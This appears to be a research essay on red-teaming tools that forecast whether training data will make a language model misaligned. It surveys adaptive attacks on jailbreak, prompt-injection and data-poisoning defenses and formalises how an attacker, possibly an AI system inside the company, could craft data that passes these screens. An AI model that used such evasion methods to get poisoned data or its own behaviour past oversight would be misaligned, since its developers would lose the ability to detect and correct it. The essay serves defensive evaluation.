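By 2020 many designers knew they were supposed to test their defenses with adaptive attacks, and they did. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, examined thirteen defenses whose designers had tried to do this, and circumvented all of them. The designers' own attacks had been incomplete. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because someone has to understand each defense and tune the attack to it.

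This is more worrying than the earlier results because these designers already knew the rule. But Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses for their teaching value, so the result is not a good estimate of how often published defenses fail. The two earlier studies give better estimates, because one covered the first papers to appear on detection and the other covered the defenses of one type at one conference, which left little room to pick easy targets.

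### Language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on twelve defenses for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce harmful content. Others targeted prompt injections, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or an email to hijack a model working for someone else. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

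Prompt Sandwiching is a defense that repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Ready-made attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but a tailored search succeeded more than 95% of the time. MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist prompt injections, and the success rate against it rose from 2% with ready-made attacks to 96% with tailored ones. Four other defenses were separate filters that screen text for attacks. Three of them let through more than 90% of tailored attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

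Nasr and colleagues think language-model defenses are tested less well against tailored attacks than image defenses were a decade earlier. Designers had often reused fixed sets of malicious prompts known to work on older models. Others had run off-the-shelf attack programs with little computing power and without adapting them to the defense. Nasr and colleagues adapted existing search methods to each defense and ran them for longer, so the designers could probably have found most of these weaknesses before publishing.

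Secrecy helped MELON, a defense against prompt injection, but not nearly enough. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. Attackers aren't supposed to know about the second run. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it. These results fit the old security rule that a defense should still work after its design is published.

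Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants as a group succeeded in all of them. The comparison favors the humans, because one success by anyone counted for the whole group. But a real defense has to withstand the best attacker it faces, so the group result is the relevant one.

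### Poisoned data that passed the filters

All of those attacks target a model that has already been trained. The closest precedent for an attack on a forecast involves training data instead. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studies data sanitization, a common precaution in which a developer removes anomalous examples before training in the hope of removing any poisoned ones. The attacker faces nearly the same problem as one trying to fool a forecaster, because the data must pass an inspection before training and still change the trained model.

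The tests used two classifiers. One separated spam from legitimate email, using messages from the energy company Enron, and the other separated favorable from unfavorable film reviews on IMDB. The attacker could add poisoned examples amounting to 3% of the training data and wanted the trained classifier to make as many mistakes as possible.

This attacker faced five filters, each with a different criterion for anomalous examples. One measured how far an example lay from its nearest neighbors. Another measured how badly a model fitted it, and a third checked whether it departed from the main patterns of variation in the data.

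The researchers first tested the filters against existing attacks, none of which took the filters into account, and the filters stopped all of them. Based on those tests alone, they could have reported five working defenses. They then built three attacks that searched for the most damaging data that would still pass the filters. These attacks raised the spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and the error rate on film reviews from 12% to 29%.

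The contrast between the two rounds is good evidence about testing because the filters and the classification tasks stayed the same. The earlier attacks failed because their designers ignored the filters, so those failures showed almost nothing about how the filters would perform against an attacker who took them into account.

The filters estimated what normal data look like from a training set that already contained the poison. Some forecasters avoid this weakness. Anthropic's persona vector method, for instance, compares each response with the one the untrained model would have given, and an attacker who controls only the dataset can't change how that model responds. The decomposed forecaster of Chen and colleagues uses a formula fitted to earlier training runs, so it also avoids the weakness as long as the attacker did not supply data for those runs.

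There are other reasons not to read the result as a prediction about forecasters. The classifiers were simple and could give only two answers, and the attacker wanted to cause more mistakes, not to instill a new disposition such as dishonesty. The result is still relevant to forecasters because an attacker who controlled only 3% of the data could both pass an inspection and do damage.

### Designers who attacked their own screen

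Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, ran an adaptive test on their own data screen, which protects models that summarize documents. The screen first estimates how strongly each fine-tuning example influenced the model and flags the most influential fifth as suspects. It then checks the suspects for signs of tampering, such as a gloomy summary of a cheerful article or a changed fact.

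With 10% of the data poisoned, the screen had a recall of 90.4%, meaning that it caught that share of the poisoned examples. Thota and Nilizadeh then prepared poison whose influence was spread across high, medium and low levels, and recall fell to 73.8%. The share of poisoned examples that escaped thus rose from 9.6% to 26.2%, nearly three times as many. (These are shares of examples within a dataset, whereas a forecaster's miss rate is a share of whole datasets.)

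The real drop may have been larger. In the main results for one model, 86% of the examples with reversed sentiment reached the top fifth, but the reported recall was 93%. That would be impossible if recall counted every poisoned example, so it probably counts only those the first step selected. If the adaptive poison was spread evenly, the first step would have missed most of it, and the 73.8% would not count those misses.

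The attack was also mild. Thota and Nilizadeh tried a fixed variant, and they don't describe revising the poison after seeing which examples the screen had caught. A persistent attacker would probably do better, which would make 73.8% an optimistic estimate.

Their second defense tests the finished model by making small edits to the opening sentences of documents and measuring how much the summaries change. It still flagged every poisoned model, and they conclude that the two defenses complement each other. That's reasonable for a developer who has both the data and the model, but the second defense doesn't help with forecasting, because it only works after the model has been trained on the poisoned data.

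### The recurring faults

Five faults account for most of the misleading results, and each has a counterpart in tests of forecasters.

| Fault | Earlier example | Counterpart for forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Language-model defenses tested on known malicious prompts | The benchmark of Chen and colleagues has a fixed set of datasets |
| Generic attack | Poison designed without regard to the filters | Ye and colleagues searched for data that would surprise their own AI auditors, not later forecasters |
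| Small budget | Off-the-shelf attacks run with little computing power | A red team that can afford only a few training runs |
| Attack on the wrong component | Altered images made to fool a classifier, with no attempt to fool its detector | Chen and colleagues chose harmful examples that passed a safety monitor, which was not the forecaster |
| Designers as the only attackers | The thirteen defenses re-tested in 2020 | A forecasting team that tests its method only on its own attack data |

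Nobody has yet run the tests described in the third and fifth rows, so those faults can still be avoided. The other three rows apply to existing work, although neither Chen and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues present their data as an adaptive test.

Attacks on the wrong component are the easiest to overlook, because even a strong attack that took a lot of work can prove nothing. Suppose a red team produces data that the decomposed forecaster's auditor describes as harmless, but the model that scores the auditor's report detects the problem in the raw examples, so the forecast stays high. The red team might conclude that the forecaster is robust, when it had tested only the auditor.

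The fifth fault arises partly because few people want to break something they have just spent a year building, and partly because designers tend to test the weaknesses they have thought of, which they have usually fixed already. Nasr and colleagues still advise designers to try breaking their own defenses by hand, because designers are often in the best position to find the weak points. If designers do break their own defense, the result is convincing, but their failure to break it should count for much less than a failure by outsiders who wanted to succeed.

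All five faults make a defense look better than it is, so averaging over many flawed tests does not cancel the errors the way it would if they were random. Ten designers who each use a fixed set of old attacks will agree with one another and may all be wrong.

### The defenses that held up

The two defenses that survived the 2018 study both used adversarial training, in which the designers train a network on images altered to fool it. Nasr and colleagues write that this has produced meaningful robustness only when the attack runs inside the training loop, so that each new batch of altered images targets the current network. Even then, the protection covers only the kinds of attack used in training. The best-known version held up in the sense that its designers had measured its strength honestly, but it classified slightly under half of attacked color photographs correctly.

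Training on a fixed set of attacks did not work for images or for language models. Three of the twelve defenses, including MetaSecAlign, used this approach, and tailored attacks got past all three. There are also certified defenses, which come with a mathematical proof covering a limited range of attacks.

Nasr and colleagues found nothing comparable for language models. The best filter, PIGuard, still let through 71% of the tailored attacks. They still think filters are worth having, because filters stop some careless or opportunistic attackers. A forecaster that does poorly against expert attackers could be useful for the same reason.

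A forecaster could in principle go through something like adversarial training. Its designers would collect attack data that fooled it, refit it on those data, invite the red team to try again, and repeat. Testing whether an altered image fools a classifier takes a fraction of a second, but testing whether a dataset really produces the target behavior requires training the target model. Adversarial training, the one approach with a decent record on images, would therefore be far slower and more expensive for forecasters.

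### How far the lessons carry over

Much of this evidence comes from a rather artificial test. In the standard version, the attacker may change each pixel only slightly, for example by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Justin Gilmer and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that few real attackers face such a limit. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, draw on it or use a different picture. If the test is unrealistic, we can perhaps learn little from these failures about real security.

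The objection is right about the contest, but the defenses failed even though the limit on pixel changes restricted the attacker. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. The same pattern appeared in the study of poisoned data and the study of language-model defenses, neither of which required changes to be imperceptible.

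The image results probably overstate the danger to forecasters in one respect. An attacker working on images can change pixels in tiny steps, use the gradient to find a better attack, and test each attempt with very little computation. Few searches in computer security are that convenient. Someone who wants to fool a forecaster has to choose whole texts and can verify success only by training a model. The failure rate of 42 out of 44 is therefore a poor estimate of the odds that a given forecaster will fail. The faults in the tests apply to forecasting much better than the failure rate does, because they don't depend on pixels or gradients.

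Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since researchers turned to language models. People can disagree about whether an answer is harmful, whereas a misclassified image is an objective fact. There is also no natural limit on what an attacker may write. Automated attacks do worse than skilled people, so an evaluator can't rely on the strongest known program alone. A careful poisoning experiment also needs comparison runs without the poison, and a single training run of a large model can cost millions of dollars.

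Rando and colleagues report several opposing views. Some researchers think the problems only look harder because the field has moved from toy versions to real ones. Others think jailbreaks are simpler than adversarial images in one way, since there are some answers a model should never give. Still others are satisfied with layers of imperfect defenses that make failure unlikely. Rando and colleagues accept that such layers protect ordinary users, but they doubt there has been much progress against determined attackers, and they argue that progress is harder to judge when systems are complicated and secret.

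Forecasting avoids some of these difficulties. Chen and colleagues use a fixed set of questions and a numerical threshold to define in advance when a behavior has emerged, so an attacker and a defender can agree on who won. Fine-tuning a small open model also costs far less than training a large one from scratch, which makes the comparison runs affordable. The drawback of this definition is that a red team could win or lose on the multiple-choice questions without the model's behavior in conversation changing in the same way.

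Errors in judging whether an attack succeeded are harder to avoid. Many researchers use a language model as the judge, and Rando and colleagues warn that a defense built on a similar model can score almost perfectly just because the two share blind spots. The same could happen with a forecaster. If it and the judge are closely related models, both could miss a subtle kind of manipulation. The forecaster would predict no change from a dataset that teaches this behavior, and the judge would find nothing wrong with the trained model. The test would then record a correct forecast even though the attack had worked.

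Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to advance the science study narrow problems with exact rules, much like the limit on pixel changes that gave image research something definite to measure. Koh and colleagues studied such a problem, with two classification tasks, five filters and an attacker who controlled 3% of the data. A comparable problem for forecasts might have one target model, one behavior and a cap on the number of examples the attacker may add.

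## What changes when the attack is a training dataset instead of a prompt or an image?

Someone attacking a forecast with a training dataset has to train a model to confirm that the attack worked, while someone attacking with a prompt or an image can see the result right away. This affects almost every part of a test.

### The attacker's problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attack on an image classifier as a search for the most damaging small change:

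maximize *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) over all *δ* in *S*

Here *x* is the image, *y* is its correct label, and *θ* is the network's weights, which stay fixed. The change to the pixels is *δ*, and *S* is the set of allowed changes. The loss *L* is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Computing *L* for any candidate *δ* takes one pass through the network.

The corresponding problem for someone attacking a forecast is:

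maximize [average over *r* of *s*(*T*(*M*, *D*, *r*), *B*)] − *s*(*M*, *B*) over all *D* in *A*

subject to *f*(*D*, *M*, *B*) < *t* and *u*(*D*) ≥ *u*₀

- *D* is the training dataset, and *A* is the set of datasets that the attacker is able or allowed to submit.
- *M* is the target model and *B* the target behavior.
- *T* is the training recipe, which turns *M* and *D* into a trained model.
- *r* stands for the chance events in training, such as the order of the examples.
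- *s* is how often a model shows the behavior, from 0 to 1.
- *f* is the forecast, and *t* is the threshold at which the developer flags a dataset.
- *u* is how well the data serve their stated purpose, and *u*₀ is the least that the developer would accept.

The attacker tries to maximize the average increase in the behavior caused by training. The condition on *u* excludes datasets that the developer would have no reason to use. For example, a dataset offered as business training has to teach business skills.

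The attack on data filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* is the closest earlier version of this problem. There, too, the data affects the damage only through the weights the classifier learns, so testing a candidate properly means training on it. Even for simple linear classifiers, the exact problem was too hard to solve, so the attackers used approximations. Running *T* for a language model takes far more compute.

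| | Image | Prompt | Training dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker chooses | Small changes to pixels | Text of almost any kind | Up to thousands of examples |
| What confirms success | One pass through the network | One or more answers, which someone has to judge | A training run, then many answers from before and after it |
| What chance affects | Usually very little | The model's answers | The training and the answers |
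| Who usually commits first | The defender | The defender | The attacker |

### An effect that may not recur

An image attacker can search very thoroughly because checking each attempt takes little compute. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around a single image, and the losses it reached were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. This suggested that attacks of the same type would find little more. An equally thorough search for one attack dataset would take at least 100,000 training runs. A red team that stops after 50 runs has no comparable reason to think it came close to the best attack.

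A successful training run is also less conclusive than a misclassified image, because the same data can have different effects in different runs. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of their open models twice on insecure code, with different random seeds (numbers that determine the chance events in training). Three of the twelve models became significantly misaligned with only one of the two seeds. They measured misalignment as the gap between models trained on insecure and secure code, on a scale of 0 to 10. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was a statistically significant 2.06 with one seed and a nonsignificant 0.99 with the other. The timing also varied, with one large Qwen model showing no significant misalignment through step 24 of 40 with one seed, but only through step 12 with the other.

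Larger effects are easier to reproduce. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes an experiment with five similarly fine-tuned models in each condition. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed, but fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case. Chance therefore matters most for attacks that only just succeed, and an attacker trying to keep the forecast low may well end up with such an attack.

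Attack success is harder to judge for datasets than for images because the forecast is a probability. A dataset that produces the behavior in one run out of ten is consistent with a forecast of 0.1. If that forecast is accurate, a red team that trains once has a 10% chance of seeing the behavior and wrongly concluding that the forecast failed. Three successes in three independent runs would have a probability of only 0.1%, so they would be much better evidence that the forecast was wrong. If the developer's threshold is 0.5, a dataset with an accurate forecast of 0.4 will pass and often do harm because the threshold is too high, not because the forecast is wrong.

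### Deciding that a behavior rose

Whoever runs the test must also decide what counts as a rise. Chen and colleagues estimate that if they collected the models' multiple-choice answers again, 2.2% of all their test labels would change, as would 5.9% of the labels that say the behavior emerged. Four of the cases labeled as emerged had rises of less than one percentage point, and their labels would change 32% of the time. Collecting four times as many answers would reduce the overall share of labels that change to 0.5%.

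These figures are reassuring about the questions, but they leave out any variation between training runs because the estimate simulates new answers from the same trained models.

The labels also depend on the harmless datasets used to measure a model's normal drift. When Chen and colleagues left out one of the six datasets, 8 of the 426 test labels changed, all from "did not emerge" to "emerged". A red team attacking a new target model would need its own harmless training runs to know whether a small rise counted as a success. A real attacker wouldn't need them, because the label doesn't affect the damage.

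Trying many datasets makes chance successes more likely. Chen and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.76% for their rule on harmless data. If that rate held elsewhere, a red team that tried 1,000 harmless datasets against one behavior would get about eight apparent successes. The team would be especially likely to keep those eight, because it would be selecting the datasets that score well.

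### How far the data may be altered

For images, the set *S* is easy to write down, even if the limit is artificial. Researchers have not agreed on a comparable limit for *A*. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) lists five limits that an attacker might face, and each has a rough counterpart for training data.

| The attacker may submit | Possible counterpart for a dataset |
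|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody could detect | A known dataset with edits that a reviewer comparing the two versions would miss |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A known dataset with reworded answers that mean the same |
| Anything that looks like a real input | A new dataset that resembles ordinary fine-tuning data |
| Anything with the required content | Any dataset that teaches the stated task, however odd it looks |
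| Anything at all | Any dataset |

The condition on *u* in the formal problem imposes the limit in the fourth row. Ye and colleagues went further and looked for datasets that resemble ordinary fine-tuning data. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, who broke the data filters, capped the number of added examples but allowed ones a human expert might find strange. Results under such different rules are hard to compare, and a forecaster that withstands attacks under one rule may fail under another.

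*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum et al., 2020) re-tested well-known image poisoning attacks whose designers said the altered pictures looked natural. Some of the pictures did not look natural, and one attack made a cat unrecognizable. Every attack became less effective when all of them were held to the same small limit on pixel changes.

They also criticized the usual measure of an attacker's budget, which is the percentage of the training data that the attacker may modify. Attacks' success depended strongly on dataset size even when this percentage stayed the same, so a test of a forecaster should state the number of altered examples as well as their share.

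Prompts have no agreed limit either, which allows trivial attacks. Rando and colleagues give the example of asking a model to repeat harmful text, which technically produces harmful output but reveals no new weakness. When the attack is a training dataset, the forecast helps exclude such cases. A dataset full of open lies should get a high forecast for deception, and if it doesn't, the forecaster has a serious fault that the developer would want to know about.

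### A different model or recipe

An attacker may not have the target model or know how the developer will train it. Attackers usually build the attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target. Image poisoning was sensitive to differences in the model and training. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that one attack's success rate fell from 88% to 19% when training included standard steps such as randomly flipping and cropping the pictures. Another attack's rate fell from 69% to as low as 18% on a more widely used type of network.

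Side effects in language models may transfer more reliably, since most of the datasets that Ye and colleagues found using one small model also worked on five others. But susceptibility to misalignment varies widely between models, so an attacker who can't test on the target runs a real risk that the dataset won't work on it.

The developer can also choose the training recipe after receiving the data. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, seven combinations of model and seed became misaligned after training on insecure code. In five of them, the model had learned at least 90% of the task before significant misalignment appeared, so the developer could have stopped training early and lost little task performance. For GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

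Nobody had built the insecure code to resist early stopping, however. With medical data, early stopping avoided the unwanted effect in only 67% of cases. An attacker who expected a short training run could look for data that produce the effect early in training.

### Who moves last

With prompts and images, the developer usually has to release a model first, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like. An attacker who uses training data has to commit before the developer does. Once the developer has saved a copy of a posted text or delivered dataset, the attacker can't change that copy, but the developer can still improve the forecaster and run it on the old data.

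The best precedent comes from facial recognition. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) studies Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that people can use to slightly alter their photos before posting them. If a company collects the altered photos and trains on them, its system is supposed to misidentify those people in ordinary photos. Here the attacker is a person protecting their privacy, and the defender is the company.

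Against a system with no countermeasures, the tools raised the error rate for their users from 8% to between 55% and 77%. Acting as the company, the researchers then ran the public tools on other people's photos and trained the system to treat the altered and original versions alike. The system then misidentified people who had used the tools no more often than it misidentified the average person. A separate detector caught 99.8% of the altered photos.

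The company didn't even need to know about the tools, because it could wait. An updated version of Fawkes always caused errors in the recognition model it targeted, but it failed against MagFace, which had come out a month before the update. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a system the researchers built on CLIP, an OpenAI model released in the same month as LowKey. Switching tools didn't restore people's privacy either. When half of a person's photos had the old Fawkes alterations and half had the new ones, the error rate was only 6%.

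Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race here, because the photos have to fool every future system, while each new system only has to handle old photos. Their experiments used curated celebrity photos and had only one person at a time using the tools, which may have made the company's task easier, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on those details.

Gilmer and colleagues had made the general point three years earlier. An attacker whose procedure does not depend on the defender's model produces a fixed kind of data, so the defender can collect samples and learn to handle them. The defender loses this advantage when the procedure depends on the model, because updating the model then changes the attack.

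The attacker's access to the forecaster matters more than whether the data or the forecast comes first. If the forecaster is public, or the attacker has a private copy, the attacker can revise the dataset until the forecast is low and only then submit it. In effect, the developer has moved first, as with an image classifier. The developer regains the last move only by changing the forecaster after the data arrive, in a way that matters for this particular attack.

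A developer can improve its forecaster after an attacker has released the training data, but it has to do so before deploying a model trained on that data. A facial recognition company loses little by waiting, since people's faces change slowly and old photos stay useful for years. A developer who trains today and improves the forecaster months later may have a misaligned model in use in the meantime. Anthropic found the fault in its business training only after it had deployed the model, and the remedy came with the next model.

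Repeated deliveries also weaken the advantage. In the face recognition case, a company that learns to handle old photos can ignore new ones until it can defeat the latest tool. But a developer who wants to teach a model a new skill needs new data. A contractor who supplies a batch every week and learns which ones the developer rejects can adapt between batches.

It is also unclear how much waiting for better models would help. As recognition systems improved, they became more robust to these alterations, but Ye and colleagues found that larger language models were not reliably better at predicting side effects.

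A test can measure either situation, as long as its report makes clear which one. If the designers freeze the forecaster before the red team begins, the result shows how well it performs against an attacker who moves last. If they update it afterward and rerun it on the same data, the result shows how much a developer gains by waiting, but a good score is little evidence that the frozen forecaster would perform well.

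### Which side benefits

The developer has several practical advantages over the attacker. An attacker must pay for training runs to learn whether an idea works, and the attack can still fail because of an unlucky random seed, an unfamiliar model or an unexpected training recipe. An outsider who plants text on the web may never find out whether the attack succeeded. The developer can store the data, try several forecasters and change the training recipe.

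The attacker has fewer advantages, but a developer can't count on the attacker's disadvantages to cancel them out. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that some poisoned data survived strong data-level screening.

The attacker also chooses the behavior, while the developer has to think of it in advance. Bakman and colleagues trained models on animal breeding, and the models became misaligned about gender equality. But on the standard questions for emergent misalignment, Llama-3-8B gave misaligned answers only 1.8% of the time. A forecaster asked only about general misalignment could correctly predict almost no change and still miss the harm.

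A developer who already knows which behavior is at risk can correct it with few added examples. In a similar experiment on privacy, Bakman and colleagues found that adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to 1,000 training examples did not reliably help, but adding just 50 good examples about privacy brought misalignment back to its original level. An attacker would therefore try to keep the developer from learning which behavior is at risk.

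High training costs help the attacker as well as the defender, because a developer who doubts a forecast also has to train the model to check it. The attacker can spread the cost over many attempts and needs only one to succeed.

How much these differences help the developer therefore depends mostly on who is attacking. They help a good deal against an outsider who posts text on the web without access to the forecaster, the target model or the training recipe. They help much less against an insider who can use all three before handing over the data, though that attacker still has to pay for training and allow for randomness in the results.

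## How much should the test attacker know about the forecaster?

A forecaster can do well in a test just because the red team (the people or AI systems playing the attacker) knew nothing about the forecaster, so whoever reports the result has to state what the red team knew. The five levels below range from no knowledge to complete knowledge, and each row adds to the rows before it.

| The red team has | If the attack succeeds | If the attack fails | Real attacker it resembles |
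|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The forecaster misses even data that nobody aimed at it | Hardly any evidence about deliberate attacks | An outsider who doesn't know that anyone makes forecasts |
| The published method | Reading the paper is enough to beat the forecaster | It resists informed guesses made without feedback | An outsider who posts text on the web |
| Past verdicts | Ordinary feedback is enough | It resists an attacker who has seen that many verdicts | A contractor who delivers data in batches |
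| Queries to the forecaster | Trial and error is enough | It resists that number of queries | An employee, or an AI system that prepares data and checks them with the tool |
| A full copy | Attack data exist, but a less informed attacker might not find them | The strongest evidence, within the team's skill and budget | Someone who worked on the tool, including an AI system |

A real attacker's knowledge may be patchier than this. A contractor could see which batches a developer rejects without knowing how the developer decides.

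An attacker with a full copy of the forecaster can do everything a less informed attacker can. So security against full knowledge implies security against partial knowledge, but not the reverse, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out. The inference holds only for the best possible attack, which a red team may not find. A red team with a full copy should therefore also try attacks that use only queries, which beat some of the image defenses that disrupted gradients.

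Carlini and colleagues consider resistance to an attacker who doesn't know about the defense "an absolute bare-minimum". Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of ten image detectors included such an attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against it. The two researchers now regret not making this clear, and they discourage others from citing the study to justify such a weak test.

Attackers with query access can also see different amounts of the forecaster's output. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who see a model's probabilities from those who see only its final output, and a forecaster can likewise return either a probability or only a verdict of "pass" or "flag". Some forecasters also give reasons, which are even more useful to an attacker. In the evolutionary search by Ye and colleagues, the model that revised each dataset plan received both the judges' scores and their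 written reasons.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The usual argument for assuming a well-informed attacker comes from military cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for ciphers that armies could use in the field. One was that a cipher system must not need to be secret, and that its capture by the enemy should cause no trouble. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated this as the assumption that "the enemy knows the system". Only the key has to stay secret, and the users can change it quickly if it leaks.

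Attackers could already know how at least one forecaster works. Chen and colleagues have published their code, data and prompts, and the weights in the formula of their decomposed forecaster. The two language models that read the data are commercial products, so anyone willing to pay for them could build a close copy of the forecaster and query it in private. For this forecaster, knowing the published method is therefore little different from having a full copy.

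Methods that measure the target model's internal activity are harder to copy. An attacker who has read Anthropic's work on persona vectors still needs the target model's weights, or a substitute model that responds similarly, to compute the forecast.

The principle matters most when the attacker is an AI system that writes training data. Such a system may have read the papers during training or be able to look them up. It could also have written some of the forecaster's code, and a company that uses the same model to build the forecaster and prepare the data has no good reason to assume it didn't. If the data-writing model is closely related to the auditor, it may also be good at guessing what the auditor will notice, although nobody seems to have measured this.

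*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) proposes that a convincing test of an image defense should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and how its designers trained it, and let the attacker query the model. This minimum doesn't include a full copy of the model. For a forecaster, the equivalent is an attacker who knows the method and how its designers fitted it, and who can submit datasets and see the forecasts.

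### When secrecy helps

A test in which the attacker has full knowledge of the forecaster doesn't measure how much protection secrecy gives. Suppose a red team with a full copy of the forecaster finds attack data in two days. A developer worried about text from the web would also want to know whether someone without a copy would need a week or would probably never succeed. The experiments on MELON, the prompt-injection defense with a hidden second run, are a useful model. Nasr and colleagues attacked it both with and without knowledge of the secret, and found that secrecy gave only modest protection.

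Judges kept out of the attacker's search may help more. Ye and colleagues kept only evolved datasets that the search's own judges scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for apparent harmlessness. They then asked three language models not used in the search to pick each dataset's side effect from a list of eight. At least one of the three was right for 80% of the final collection.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the new auditors knew that every dataset had a side effect, which a real forecaster would not know, and only about a third of the collection came from the evolutionary search. Still, data that look harmless to the judges an attacker can consult may look suspicious to another judge.

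Carlini and colleagues consider a secret legitimate only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Some of a forecaster's possible secrets meet these conditions much better than others.

The threshold for flagging a dataset is easy to replace, but keeping it secret gives little protection. Any usable threshold has to pass most harmless data, so an attacker can aim for a forecast as low as harmless data usually get. An attacker with a private copy of the forecaster can also work out the threshold from a few verdicts, because each well-chosen submission halves the possible range, and seven would narrow a range of width 1 to less than 0.01.

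A random choice made anew for each review is a better secret. Suppose an auditor reads 150 of a dataset's 1,000 examples, chosen at random, and flags the dataset if it reads any of the ten that reveal the attack. The attacker can't know which examples the auditor will read, and the auditor has about a 20% chance of missing all ten. But if the attacker may submit the same dataset five times, the chance that it passes at least once rises to about 67%. The developer can prevent this by keeping the first verdict for unchanged data. Random sampling also doesn't help against data like the number sequences in subliminal learning, where no single example looks wrong.

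A developer can also keep an entire second forecaster private. Nobody can find its blind spots by querying it if its verdicts never reach the people or systems that supply the data. But it adds little if it is too similar to the public one, and it is hard to replace after a leak because there are few good forecasters. The target model's weights are also hard to replace if they leak, because the developer would have to train another model.

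Query limits make an attack harder only if the attacker can't build a copy of the forecaster and query it privately. An attacker could copy the decomposed forecaster, so limiting queries to the developer's own system would stop very little.

Secrecy is most dependable against an outsider who never learns what happened to the data, and least dependable against an AI system working inside the company, which may have access to the forecaster's code and to records of past reviews. Testing with a red team that has a full copy of the forecaster gives a better basis for deciding whether to trust it. A second test with a red team that knows less can then show how much protection a particular secret adds.

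### Passing on the second try

An attacker with no access to the forecaster can still learn from its verdicts, and so can an honest supplier. Suppose a developer flags a dataset, and the supplier changes and resubmits it. The supplier only wants to fix the problem, but will stop once the forecaster passes the data, even if the problem remains.

Chen and colleagues built a loop like this for cleaning data. In each round, the forecaster estimates the risk of each behavior and a classifier deletes examples that show a flagged behavior. The loop stops when no estimate is higher than it would be for harmless data.

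They tried the loop on 900 UltraChat conversations mixed with 100 sycophantic answers about business. Compared with no cleaning, it reduced the misalignment that training added by 59% in one model and 26% in another, as measured by the multiple-choice questions. Some of the remaining 41% and 74% may be the ordinary drift that any fine-tuning causes.

MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, explains why the response to a failed test matters. In his example, only 10% of the available ideas for training an AI produce an aligned one. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones. A developer tries ideas at random, throws away every AI that fails and keeps the first one that passes. Out of 100 AIs, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones would pass, so the AI the developer keeps has a 50% chance of being aligned.

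Now suppose the developer trains the AI to pass the test, and a misaligned AI needs only a slight change to do so. The chance of alignment is then probably about 10%, the same as with no test, because training has only made the misalignment undetectable. MacDermott concludes that training against a misalignment detector is doomed, but that using one to check the finished model (validation) is a good idea.

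He accepts that real validation falls somewhere in between, since developers use past scores to choose what to try next. He also accepts that validation helps little if aligned AIs are very rare. If 1% of AIs are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to just 2%. A commenter added that the ideas may succeed or fail together, in which case trying another one helps less.

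The reply *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* rejects a clean division between training and validation because ordinary training objectives already include many rough proxies for alignment. It argues that how well a developer can still measure alignment depends on what the developer leaves out of training. That seems right, but it doesn't contradict MacDermott's main point, which is about what happens to a particular test once someone optimizes against it.

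For forecasts, discarding a flagged dataset and commissioning an unrelated one is close to MacDermott's random draws. Editing the flagged dataset until it passes is closer to training against the test. Chen and colleagues also suggest using the forecaster's output as a reward for a model that generates training data, which would fully be training against the test. This is meant to produce safer data, but low forecasts for that model's output would be much weaker evidence of safety than low forecasts for data that nobody had optimized this way.

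### A worked example

The invented forecaster from earlier, with a miss rate of 25% and a false alarm rate of 15%, passed 146 of 200 datasets, including 10 of the 40 harmful ones. So 6.8% of the datasets that passed were harmful. If the developer discards the other 54 and orders unrelated replacements from the same sources, the harmful share of passing datasets stays at 6.8% on average, however many rounds this takes.

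Suppose instead that the suppliers revise the flagged datasets and resubmit them. The revisions change the wording but leave the harm in place, and each revised dataset has the same chance of passing as before. These are the average running totals:

| Round | Harmful datasets passed | Harmless datasets passed | Harmful share of all passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 136.0 | 6.8% |
| 2 | 17.5 | 156.4 | 10.1% |
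| 3 | 23.1 | 159.5 | 12.7% |
| 4 | 27.3 | 159.9 | 14.6% |
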